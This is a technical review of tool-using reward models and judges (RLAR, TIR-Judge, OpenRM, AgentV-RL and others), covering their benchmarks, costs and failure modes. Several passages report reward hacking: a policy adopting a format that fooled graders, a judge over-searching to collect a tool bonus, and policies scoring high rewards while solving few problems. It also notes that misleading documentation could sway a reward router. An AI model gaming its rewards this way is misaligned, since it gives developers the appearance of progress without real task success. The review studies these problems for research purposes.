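Feng and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies, each for 80 steps, on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table shows the average score across nine tests.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.81 | 29.12 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama, a static reward model | 23.47 | 29.25 |
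| Skywork-Critic, a single-pass judge | 34.05 | 39.07 |
| GPT-5 as a single-pass judge | 39.89 | 45.85 |
| Rewards that people designed for each task | 33.56 | 44.40 |
| RLAR | 41.73 | 47.16 |

The paper's headline gains of 10.4% and 61.9% are relative to the untrained policies. RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is much smaller, at 1.8 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. More than half of the Qwen lead comes from two extra correct answers on a pair of 30-problem competition mathematics tests. The GPT-5 judge did better on the conversation test, though GPT-5 also graded it.

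RLAR's advantage over the static reward models is clearer, especially on mixed tasks. When Qwen was trained with any of the three static models that returned only a number, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32% to zero. Qwen had adopted the answer format required by another mathematics dataset, so the automatic grader rejected its answers. Feng and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. A matching program helps here because it rewards an answer only if the answer appears in the required place.

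Training with RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 processor-hours, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 processor-hours when GPT-5 made every judgement. The paper gives no comparable figures for the static reward models, which can run locally without paid calls.

Most of RLAR's scores still came from static models. In the paper's count of tool use, 96.4% of calls went to learned reward models, and one model received 52.5%. For these calls, the agent chose a model to score the answer but gathered no new evidence about that answer. This count is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, in which removing the generated programs sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming. The paper does not explain how so few calls to these programs could have had such a large effect.

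### When routing goes wrong

RewardAgent's results show roughly how much routing errors lower accuracy. Peng and colleagues compared the normal router with an ideal one that always used only the check suited to the benchmark. With GPT-4o mini, ideal routing raised accuracy by two to four points. With the smaller Llama 3 8B as the router, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench. The smaller model often chose the wrong checks even though useful ones were available. Unneeded checks also do harm, because their scores are still added to the total.

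RLAR chooses among whole reward models. Feng and colleagues tested it on about 400 questions from RewardBench 2, with 50 reward models to choose from. Random choice got 78.4% right, the best single model got 87.2%, and GPT-5.1, choosing a model for each question, got 90.4%. Better selection could have raised GPT-5.1's result to at most 93.5%, because none of the models judged the remaining questions correctly.

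Averaging the models' scores did not remove the need to choose among them. The average of the top two models reached 87.4%, but the average of all 50 reached only 51.5%. Weaker models may have diluted the good judgements, and models with larger score scales may have dominated the average.

RLAR's router also depends on what developers write about their own models. Feng and colleagues found documentation with outdated claims of leading performance, and they warn that someone could write misleading documentation to get the agent to choose their model. If the agent chose a poor model this way, RLAR could keep using it for every similar task.

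### When a generated check is wrong

A faulty program makes the same error every time it runs. If an instruction forbids commas but the generated program returns 1 when a comma is present, rollouts with commas get higher advantages, and training makes the policy more likely to break the instruction. If the program counts characters when it should count words, every rollout may fail, and the equal rewards then provide no training signal about length.

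A judge that starts afresh each time also makes mistakes. Its random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but consistent ones, such as a preference for long answers, do not. Reusing a program makes all its errors consistent, but also easier to find, because a developer can read the program and correct it once.

Neither RewardAgent nor RLAR tests thoroughly for this kind of error. RewardAgent rewrites a program only when it crashes, and the comma program above would run without crashing. RLAR inspects the code and runs it on a small artificial example to see whether it returns a number. Of the 118 programs its agent wrote, 112 passed, but this test does not check whether they score answers correctly. Human inspection may be enough for simple constraints. The *VerIF* team read its generated programs and found almost no errors.

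### Reward Engine: testing checks before use

For complicated office work, a plausible check can fail in less obvious ways. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. To catch the error, a check has to recalculate the rate, and it can get this wrong by reading the wrong column.

Reward Engine drafts the requirements for a task and attaches a check to each. Some checks are programs, and others use a language model to judge evidence it has located. The system then creates three kinds of test cases: correct work, work with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label the cases without access to the checks.

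When a check disagrees with a label, Reward Engine proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if the new version fixes at least one failure, leaves no case undecided and still judges correctly every case that the old version did. This rule would probably catch the reversed comma program, as long as the test cases included answers with and without commas. Reward Engine then freezes the checks while an agent uses them to revise its work and other models choose among the finished versions.

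The protection depends on the accuracy of the labels, which language models provide. A wrong label can force a correct check to change, and the repair rule then preserves the mistake. Feng, Qi and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels were. The tests also cannot detect when the system has left out a requirement.

On two benchmarks of office and tool-use tasks, the frozen checks did not reverse the official grader's order in 82.3% and 80.5% of the pairs it ranked. Some checks may have been built after the system saw the work being compared, so these figures do not measure performance on unfamiliar outputs.

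The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. The second increase could be due to chance. Always taking the revised version gave higher shares, 56.0% and 87.5%, but slightly lower average quality. Reward Engine made many more model calls than a single run of the agent, and the paper doesn't compare them at equal compute.

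Feng, Qi and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a possible extension but did not evaluate it. The frozen checks return a list of verdicts with supporting evidence, so a training run would need a rule for combining the verdicts into one reward.

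## A judge trained to run code: TIR-Judge

RewardAgent and RLAR depend on general language models that follow written instructions about which checks to use. Xu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train TIR-Judge (TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning), which writes and runs Python while it reasons about an answer. The training rewards it for reaching the right verdict with working code. Its two versions are built on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

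### What prompting alone achieves

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) had already tested tools in judges without such training. In its system, a language model first answers questions about each of two texts, such as whether running code might help to assess it. Depending on the answers, the system calls a code interpreter, a version of it set up for mathematics, or a fact checker that splits the text into single claims and searches the web for each. The language model then uses the results to pick the better text. If no tool seems useful, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary single-pass judge.

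| Answers compared | Single-pass judge | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The detailed prompt instructs the model to write its own answer first and use it for comparison. On factual answers, switching to this prompt brought most of the improvement that web search did.

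The programming result is more striking, but part of it reflects a bias in the single-pass judges, which running the programs corrected. These judges picked the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, worse than chance. The correct programs were existing reference solutions and the faulty ones came from GPT-4, so the judges may have favoured code that resembled their own.

Tools did not help on every task. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed, the tool-using judge scored only about 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where single-pass judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. On chat and safety questions, tools lowered it by at most about 2%, largely because the system usually fell back on the single-pass judge.

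Findeis and colleagues also read 30 of the system's mistakes. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. So a judge has to learn when to use a tool and how to interpret the result, and TIR-Judge's training targets both.

### How TIR-Judge learns

During training, TIR-Judge is itself the policy. Its judgements are the rollouts, and a fixed rule scores them against known labels. The training set has 26,361 examples covering mathematics, programming, general reasoning, checkable instructions, helpfulness and safety. Some labels come from human preferences. For mathematics and checkable instructions, open models wrote the answers, which were marked right or wrong using known solutions or small programs.

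The examples also differ in format. In pointwise examples, the judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10. In pairwise examples, it picks the better of two answers, and in a small number of listwise examples, it picks the best of several.

TIR-Judge alternates between written reasoning and short Python programs, and can run up to three programs per judgement without losing reward. If a program crashes, the judge receives only the last line of the error message, which keeps the context short.

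The training update makes the judge's own words and code more or less likely, but it skips, or "masks", the interpreter's output, which the judge did not write. Xu and colleagues wanted masking to stop the judge from memorizing particular results.

The optimizer is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It compares eight judgements of each example and discards examples on which all eight are right or all eight are wrong. The reward for one judgement is

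R = Rc × (0.1 + 0.9 × B)

Rc is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the format and the tool use are both correct and 0 otherwise. Tool use is correct if the judge ran no more than three programs and all of them ran without an error. The format is correct if the verdict and code appear inside the required markers and, for safety and general helpfulness examples, the judge called no tool.

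| Judgement | Rc | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, program ran cleanly | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Right verdict, program crashed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong verdict, program ran cleanly | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If these three judgements formed a whole group, their advantages would be +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82. Training would therefore discourage the second judgement, even though its verdict was right, because the first reached the same verdict more cleanly. In a group with rewards of 0.1, 0 and 0, the advantages would be +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so a reward of 0.1 gives a strong training signal when the group contains no clean judgement.

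### Learning from a teacher or from itself

Small models are initially poor at writing code to help them judge, so Xu and colleagues prepared them in two ways. For TIR-Judge-Distill, they had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judge the training examples with a code tool. They kept about 10,000 of its judgements with the right verdict, trained the small model to imitate them, and then began reinforcement learning.

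TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without a teacher model, starting with a round of reinforcement learning on the original model. The resulting judge produces four judgements per example, and the researchers keep only those with the right verdict, correct format and error-free code. They pick one of these per example, preferring short reasoning and few tool calls. They then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the selected judgements, apply reinforcement learning again, and repeat the cycle.

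Training the 8-billion-parameter judge with Distill took 11 hours on eight high-end processors and cost about $340, including Gemini fees. Zero took 29 hours and cost about $690, but its results were often as good or better. Training the judge to imitate its own selected judgements, without reinforcement learning, brought only modest gains.

### An untrained judge with the same tool

The main test is PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers whose correctness is known. Its five parts cover broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (MBPP-Plus) and checkable instructions (IFEval). The table gives pointwise accuracy for judges built on Qwen3-8B.

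| Judge | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tool | 68.7 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 57.4 | 61.1 |
| Untrained, with code tool | 67.0 | 72.4 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 56.7 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 70.9 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 67.8 | 88.0 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 77.8 | 70.3 |

Giving the untrained model a code tool lowered its average by more than four points. The model became better at judging mathematics but much worse at judging whether answers followed instructions, the task code seems to suit best. A tie counts as half right, so giving every answer the same score would have earned 50%, well above the model's 34%.

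Crashes probably explain little of this, since syntax errors affected only about 5% of the untrained model's code. More likely, the model wrote programs that ran but tested the wrong thing, or it misread the results. After training, accuracy on the same instructions rose to about 80%. Accuracy fell slightly on graduate-level science, where short programs rarely help much.

Giving an untrained judge the tool did less harm in pairwise judging, where the judge sees both answers together. The untrained model averaged 65.5% without the tool and 65.7% with it, while the trained judges reached 73.0% and 75.7%. RewardAgent, rebuilt on the same Qwen3 model, averaged 65.6%.

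Stronger models need less training to benefit from a code tool. Without any training as a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved with the tool from 61.9% to 67.1% in pointwise judging and from 74.8% to 78.0% in pairwise judging. The 78.0% is higher than any TIR-Judge result. On RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, however, the tool lowered Gemini's pairwise accuracy from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to excessive tool calls, which sometimes made the model reach its turn limit before it finished its judgement.

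### Separating the tool from the training

Reinforcement learning could have improved the judge even without a tool. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, which supports the claim that the tool itself helps. The text-only judge did slightly better on the chat and safety questions in RM-Bench.

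In one example, the instruction is to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter "o" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a program that counted 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, and also found lower-case text in the second, so it chose the first. Qwen3-8B, without a tool, counted by reasoning in text, got 23 and 20, and chose the second answer because it mistakenly treated 20 as more than 23.

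Comparisons with other text-only judges also suggest that the benefit is concentrated in instructions that a program can check. RRM-32B, a reasoning judge with four times as many parameters, averaged 75.3% on PPE pairs, while TIR-Judge-Zero 8B averaged 75.7%. On checkable instructions, RRM-32B scored only 60.2% and TIR-Judge scored 80.8%, but on the other four parts of the benchmark, RRM-32B averaged 79.0% and TIR-Judge 74.5%. TIR-Judge had also trained on instructions that programs could check, so that part of the benchmark was fairly close to its training data. It also did well on IFBench, where programs cannot check many of the constraints, with 68.9% for Zero and 74.3% for Distill.

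### Choosing among finished answers

Xu and colleagues next used the judge for best-of-N sampling. The table shows how many tasks a policy solved when TIR-Judge-Zero 8B chose among the policy's answers by comparing them in pairs. RRM-7B, a text-only judge of similar size, also compared answers in pairs. Majority voting picks the most common answer without a judge.

| Tasks and policy | One answer | Majority vote | RRM-7B | TIR-Judge |
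|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 problems, Qwen-2.5-32B | 3 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| AIME 2024, 30 problems, Qwen-3-32B with thinking | 24 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| BigCodeBench, 1,139 tasks, DeepSeek-Coder | 285 | 328 | 379 | 448 |
| IFEval, 541 instructions, Qwen-2.5-72B | 446 | 457 | 454 | 476 |

On average across the policies tested, TIR-Judge beat RRM-7B by 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points on programming and on the AIME mathematics competitions. In mathematics, it led only with the two weaker policies and tied RRM-7B with the stronger ones.

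The judging method also mattered. When TIR-Judge scored each of Qwen-2.5-32B's answers separately instead of comparing them, the policy solved only 3 of the 30 problems, no more than with a single answer. This is a concern for GRPO, which would normally use separate scores. Xu and colleagues leave training a policy with TIR-Judge to future work, so their results don't show how well the judge would withstand optimization.

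In the TIR-Judge experiments, running code added no inference time, and the model handled more prompts per second than text-only reasoning judges. Its training examples favoured short reasoning and few tool calls, while those judges write long explanations. This result does not hold for every agentic reward model, since verifiers that work through more steps, such as AgentV-RL, take longer. Static reward models also remain faster.

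### Static models trained on far more data

Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, one of the static reward models that Xu and colleagues tested, scored higher than TIR-Judge-Zero 8B on RewardBench (93.8% against 89.1%) but much lower on PPE (54.7% against 75.7%). The static model scores each answer alone, whereas these TIR-Judge figures come from comparing pairs. When TIR-Judge-Zero also judged answers one at a time (pointwise), it scored 81.4% on RewardBench and 70.3% on PPE, so it was further behind on RewardBench and its lead on PPE was smaller.

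The large lead on PPE also disappears against newer static models, which the paper did not include. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained several such models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The version built on Qwen3-8B, the same base model as TIR-Judge, scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 75.1% on PPE. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.4% and 83.4%. Comparisons between the two papers are approximate, because their PPE figures for the older Skywork model differ by about seven points.

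These static models needed about a thousand times as much data, 26 million preference pairs. Automatic methods supplied most of the labels, but Liu and colleagues also used human annotators, who had to use a search engine when checking facts and have a language model run the code when judging programs. In a small experiment, labels from this full procedure raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for labels from people who only read the answers. The experiment suggests that developers can use tools with less computation by gathering evidence once, during labelling, and training a fast static model on the resulting labels.

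*RewardBench 2* allows a comparison by category, again between models built on Qwen3-8B. In these five categories, the judge must pick the best of several answers.

| Category | Static Skywork-Reward-V2 | TIR-Judge-Zero | TIR-Judge-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0 | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| Precise instructions | 49.1 | 45.6 | 58.1 |
| Factuality | 79.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
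| Focus on the question | 96.4 | 89.5 | 81.4 |

The Zero version of TIR-Judge beat the static model only in mathematics, and the Distill version only in precise instructions. Both categories are well suited to checking with code. The static model led by about 15 points on factuality, where a Python interpreter helps little without a source of facts.

### OpenRM, a judge trained to search

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to checking facts. Its judge, OpenRM, can search Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers before choosing between two long answers. OpenRM is built on Qwen-2.5-7B and trained with GRPO.

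Labelling long factual answers by hand is slow, so the researchers generated about 27,000 training pairs with a language model. For each pair, the model read a document, wrote a question about it, and answered the question twice, once with the document and once from memory. The answer written with the document counted as the better one.

The judge trained by Hu and colleagues gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and up to 0.5 more for choosing suitable tools. It gets nothing for a wrong verdict, however well it searched. Without the tool bonus, the judge stopped searching and its accuracy fell. When Hu and colleagues rewarded tool use even after wrong verdicts, it searched far too much, which they describe as reward hacking. A judge can therefore exploit the reward in its own training just as a policy can. The effect was milder in TIR-Judge, where adding the parts of the reward instead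 of multiplying them lowered the 4-billion-parameter Zero version's score on PPE pairs from 76.3% to 71.6%.

On 2,000 new pairs made the same way, OpenRM chose the better answer 91.3% of the time. An older static Skywork model scored 49.5%, no better than chance. Four large commercial or open models scored 51% to 58% without tools and 53% to 63% when prompted to search. RM-R1, a text-only reasoning judge, scored 68.0% after training on OpenRM's data.

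These figures probably overstate how well OpenRM checks facts. The label records which answer was written using the document, and a judge might recognize that from the wording. One answer in the paper begins by saying that "the provided information does not discuss" the subject, which suggests without any search that its writer had no relevant document. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the answer labeled better in only 33% of medical pairs, so either the answers written from memory were persuasive but wrong, or the labels do not always match quality. RM-R1's improvement from 54.2% to 68.0% shows that some of the pattern can be learned without tools, but its training method also differed from OpenRM's, so this comparison isolates the effect of tools less well than the text-only experiment with TIR-Judge.

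On more distant benchmarks, OpenRM's advantage was small. It averaged 78.5% on RewardBench and PandaLM, another set of compared answers, while the text-only judge RRM-7B averaged 78.1% after training on 15 times as much data. OpenRM led RM-R1 by nine points on RewardBench, where Hu and colleagues measured RM-R1 at 68.3%. Xu and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 85.2%, so the size of that lead depends heavily on how each team ran the test.

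*LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) later extended trained search to longer material. It presents a judge that searches over several turns while assessing medical, legal and academic-review reasoning, and reports that this judge consistently outperformed single-turn judges.

Hu and colleagues tested OpenRM's effect on a policy by having it select better and worse answers from an existing dataset, then training Qwen-2.5 policies on those pairs with DPO.

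| Policy with 7 billion parameters | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Pairs chosen by RM-R1 | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| Pairs chosen by OpenRM | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

Training on OpenRM's pairs gave the highest average score, by 0.9 points. The gain came from the tests of common misconceptions and broad knowledge, while trivia scores did not improve. The overall advantage was similar, at one point, for a smaller policy with 3 billion parameters. As with RewardAgent, the training used DPO on fixed pairs, which is an easier test than GRPO.

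## Checking mathematical solutions forwards and backwards: AgentV-RL

A mathematical solution can be wrong even when every calculation in it is right. If the question asks for the smallest of three numbers and the solver gives the middle one, rerunning the arithmetic in Python will not reveal the mistake. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a "verifier", their word for a reward model that judges whether a solution is correct. It checks each solution twice, once from the problem towards the answer and once from the answer back to the problem.

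The "RL" in AgentV-RL refers to the reinforcement learning used to train the verifier. The main experiments keep the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fixed and use the verifier to choose among the policy's solutions or suggest revisions.

The compiler for the formal language Lean is a stricter check than AgentV-RL and tests every step of a solution. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls it the "supreme verifier" in mathematics. However, it only works on solutions written in Lean, while AgentV-RL judges solutions in ordinary prose.

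### One flawed solution, two checks

Backward checking predates AgentV-RL. In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) hid a number in the question, gave a language model a candidate answer and asked it to recover the hidden number. In one example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the task is to find the smallest. Of 40 sampled solutions, 24 gave 23 and only 16 gave the correct answer, 21. But when the model had to work out the total from the answer, it got 69 from 21 in all ten attempts, and 75 from 23.

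Suppose a policy answers the same question like this:

1. The average of the three numbers is 69 / 3 = 23.
2. The middle of three consecutive odd numbers equals their average, so it is 23.
3. The smallest number is therefore 23.

AgentV-RL's forward agent would check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. The first two steps do, but the third does not, because the smallest number must be 2 less than the middle one. The backward agent would start from the claim that the smallest number is 23. The other two numbers would then be 25 and 27, and the total would be 75 instead of 69, so the backward agent can reject the answer without finding the faulty step.

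Either check can miss an error. A forward agent that only repeats the division would accept this solution. A backward agent might accept a correct answer that rests on a bad argument, or confirm that a proposed maximum is possible without checking whether a larger value exists.

The two directions can also overlap. In one of the paper's examples, a solution multiplies two polynomials incorrectly while looking for the unknowns a and b. The backward agent starts by expanding the product again and cross-checking it with Python, and a forward check would probably start there too. The agent only later tests the proposed value, b = 11/2, and finds that it fails the condition 3b + 20 = 26.

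### From a plan to a score

One trained model plays both agents, with different instructions for each. It first splits the solution into points to check, without calculating or judging anything. It then validates the points one at a time. When it needs a calculation, it writes a short Python program and waits for the result before continuing. It can write up to three programs per verification. Finally, it reviews its findings and answers "true" or "false".

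The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True" in its verdict, so it can rank two solutions that both pass. For best-of-N, Zhang, Fu and colleagues average the forward and backward scores. A solution that scores 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.6, so it loses to one that scores 0.7 in both directions. But when the verifier guides revisions, a solution passes only if both agents accept it.

### Training the verifier

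The training questions came from three public collections of mathematics problems. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each question and discarded questions where all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A language model then acted as the forward or backward agent, and the researchers kept only the verifications that reached the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B learned to imitate 15,000 of these. As with TIR-Judge, the training loss excluded the interpreter's output.

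The next stage used GRPO on another 50,000 examples. The model produced eight verifications of each solution, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

AgentV-RL's reward ignores the reasons behind a verdict. One single-pass judgement in the paper correctly rejects a geometry solution, but partly on the mistaken grounds that two runners are at the same point, even though the judgement's own coordinates for them differ. The reward would give such a judgement the full score.

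The labels may have a similar weakness. They probably record only whether the final answer is right, since such collections usually provide answers rather than graded solutions. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people inspect a mathematics model's solutions that ended in correct answers. Many contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. A verifier trained on answer labels would learn to accept such solutions.

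### Choosing among 128 solutions

In the main test, the policy generated 128 solutions to each problem, and every verifier chose one from the same set. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. Gaokao2023 contains questions from China's university entrance examination.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, static | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
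| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, static | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, static, scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, single-pass | 45.2 | 81.7 | 35.6 | 30.0 |
| AgentV-RL on Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 90.7 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, single-pass | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| AgentV-RL on Qwen3-4B | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points on MATH500 (79.0 against 53.8) is over Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a whole solution. The lead over the best outcome model tested, the larger INF-ORM, is 23.6 points.

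Most of the headline gain comes from the underlying model. Qwen3-4B, used as a single-pass judge without AgentV-RL's training, already beat Skywork by 18.6 points. AgentV-RL without Python scored 77.4, 5.0 points above the single-pass judge, and Python added another 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500. On Gaokao2023, AgentV-RL without Python beat the single-pass judge by 3.1 points, and Python added another 2.3.

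The Llama results also show how much the underlying model matters. AgentV-RL raised Llama's MATH500 score by 15.4 points, but Llama still scored well below the single-pass Qwen3-4B.

The 5.0 points that remain without Python combine the effects of training, planning, several rounds of reasoning and checking in two directions. They may also reflect different instructions, since the single-pass judge's prompt prohibited solving the problem again, except for a trivial step, and AgentV-RL's prompts did not. Without training, AgentV-RL's procedure improved on the single-pass judge by at most 2.6 points on Gaokao2023, so training probably accounts for much of the gain there. It is unclear from the paper whether the version without Python was trained without it or only lost access to it during testing. The comparison therefore isolates the tool's effect less cleanly than the TIR-Judge experiment,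 which trained a separate text-only judge.

### The closest static rival

Like Skywork's model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is static, but it is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. AgentV-RL beat it by 8.8 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on Gaokao2023. On AIME, AgentV-RL's lead was 6.6 points, or two problems out of 30. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four tests, the process reward model led by 2.1 points.

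To label their training data, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and counted a step as wrong if no attempt reached the right answer. A larger language model also judged the steps, and the researchers kept only the examples where both methods agreed on where the error was. In their own tests, they scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. Three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would give about 0.16, so one low-scoring step can give the whole solution a low score.

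Training a reward model on mathematics may matter more than having it score each step. In the same paper's best-of-8 tests, a 72-billion-parameter outcome model trained for mathematics averaged 68.9%, and a process model of the same size averaged 69.3%. The outcome models in the AgentV-RL comparison were general preference models, so their low scores do not show that scoring whole solutions works badly.

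AgentV-RL also had an advantage in the main test because the solutions were similar to those it had trained on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote both sets. The process model had trained on solutions from other Qwen models specialized in mathematics.

Another experiment tested AgentV-RL on less familiar material, with a different policy, Qwen3-8B. The verifier judged whether single answers were correct, using Python for programming tasks and web search for factual questions. Its accuracy on programming was 70.9%, compared with 57.1% for the single-pass Qwen3-4B and 64.6% for the best text-only judge. On the factual questions it scored 66.0%, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-4B and 63.0% for a text-only judge with 24 billion parameters. The factual test used only 150 questions, so its three-point lead over the text-only judge could be due to chance.

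### False acceptances and majority votes

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, its false-positive rate limits what best-of-N can achieve. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive the limit for a verifier that never rejects a correct solution:

highest possible accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

Here p is the share of the policy's solutions that are correct and α is the false-positive rate. If half the solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed 77%, however many solutions the policy generates. Reducing false positives to 10% raises the limit to 91%. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions is less harmful, because the policy can generate more of them.

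Agrawal and colleagues found that what appears to be the same Qwen process model accepted 69% of wrong steps in a benchmark of reasoning errors. AgentV-RL's continuous scores can rank the solutions it accepts, so the formula does not apply to it exactly. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.8% with 32 solutions to 79.0% with 128, whereas Skywork's stayed around 54%, which suggests that AgentV-RL handled the extra wrong solutions better. But Zhang, Fu and colleagues do not report its false-positive rate, which would matter more in training.

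They also leave out majority voting, which would have needed almost no extra computation once the 128 solutions existed, whereas verifying all of them takes about 1.07 million tokens per problem. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared voting with text-only verification using equal amounts of computation, including tests with the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct policy. On the MATH dataset, the verifier needed 64 times as much computation to match voting's best accuracy. It eventually did 5.4% better, but with 512 times as much computation. AgentV-RL may be more efficient than that verifier, but without a comparison with voting, the value of its extra checks is uncertain.

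### Using the verdict to revise a solution

In the other main experiment, the verifier described the errors in a solution and the policy then generated a new one. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, where about 47% of the first attempts were correct.

| Source of feedback | After one revision | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-pass | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, single-pass | 83.0 | 85.8 |
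| AgentV-RL on Qwen3-4B | 84.2 | 89.8 |

On AIME, AgentV-RL's feedback raised accuracy to 40% after one revision, but accuracy then fell to 33%, the same as with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The published correction rates also imply different starting accuracies on MATH500, 43.2% for AgentV-RL and 47.0% for the others, although every run should have started from the same solutions.

Revision tests more than the verifier's ability to judge, because a verifier that is better at mathematics than the policy can effectively supply the solution in its feedback. During GRPO, the policy would receive only the score.

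Neither experiment trains the policy against the verifier, so neither tests for reward hacking, which can be severe with static process models. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained only on process-model scores could earn rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

### What verification would cost in training

The paper gives the average cost of verifying one solution:

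| Verifier | Tokens | Python calls | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single-pass | 2,560 | 0 | 119.0 |
| Forward agent only | 4,114 | 0.9 | 159.1 |
| Backward agent only | 4,235 | 0.7 | 164.3 |
| Both agents | 8,349 | 1.6 | 323.4 |

Suppose a GRPO step uses 32 problems with eight rollouts each, or 256 rollouts in all. The verifier would generate

- with both agents, 256 × 8,349 ≈ 2.14 million tokens
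- with the single-pass judge, 256 × 2,560 ≈ 0.66 million tokens

AgentV-RL therefore needs about 3.3 times as many tokens at every training step.

The times cannot be multiplied by 256 in the same way, because the researchers measured them with 128 verifications running together on one processor. Two such batches, one after the other, would take roughly 11 minutes at 323.4 seconds each, compared with four minutes for the single-pass judge. The real wait could be longer, because the times are averages and a batch finishes only when its slowest verification does.

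The 323.4 seconds is the sum of the forward and backward times. If the two agents ran at the same time on separate processors, a batch would take about 164 seconds but use the same number of tokens.

These delays matter most in synchronous training, where the next step cannot begin until every rollout in the current one is complete (*DORA*, 2026). Scoring already took up most of each step in *VerIF*, and in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) it took 254 of the 390 seconds in an average early step.

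Developers can reduce the delay by scoring finished rollouts while the policy generates others. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a model-based reward made each step 80% longer than a rule-based reward did, but only 43.5% longer when scoring and generation overlapped. But reserving processors for the judge can waste capacity. *RollPacker* (2025) measured only about 23% utilization on one such processor, and its system instead runs the judge and the policy on the same hardware.

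*DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write research reports and switched off a citation reward after 650 steps. The reward no longer improved performance, and its many calls to outside services slowed training dramatically.

Using only one of AgentV-RL's two agents also reduces token use. The forward agent alone would use about 1.05 million tokens for 256 rollouts, roughly half as many as both agents together but still 60% more than the single-pass judge. Each agent alone gave competitive results in best-of-N and revision, though using both was best.

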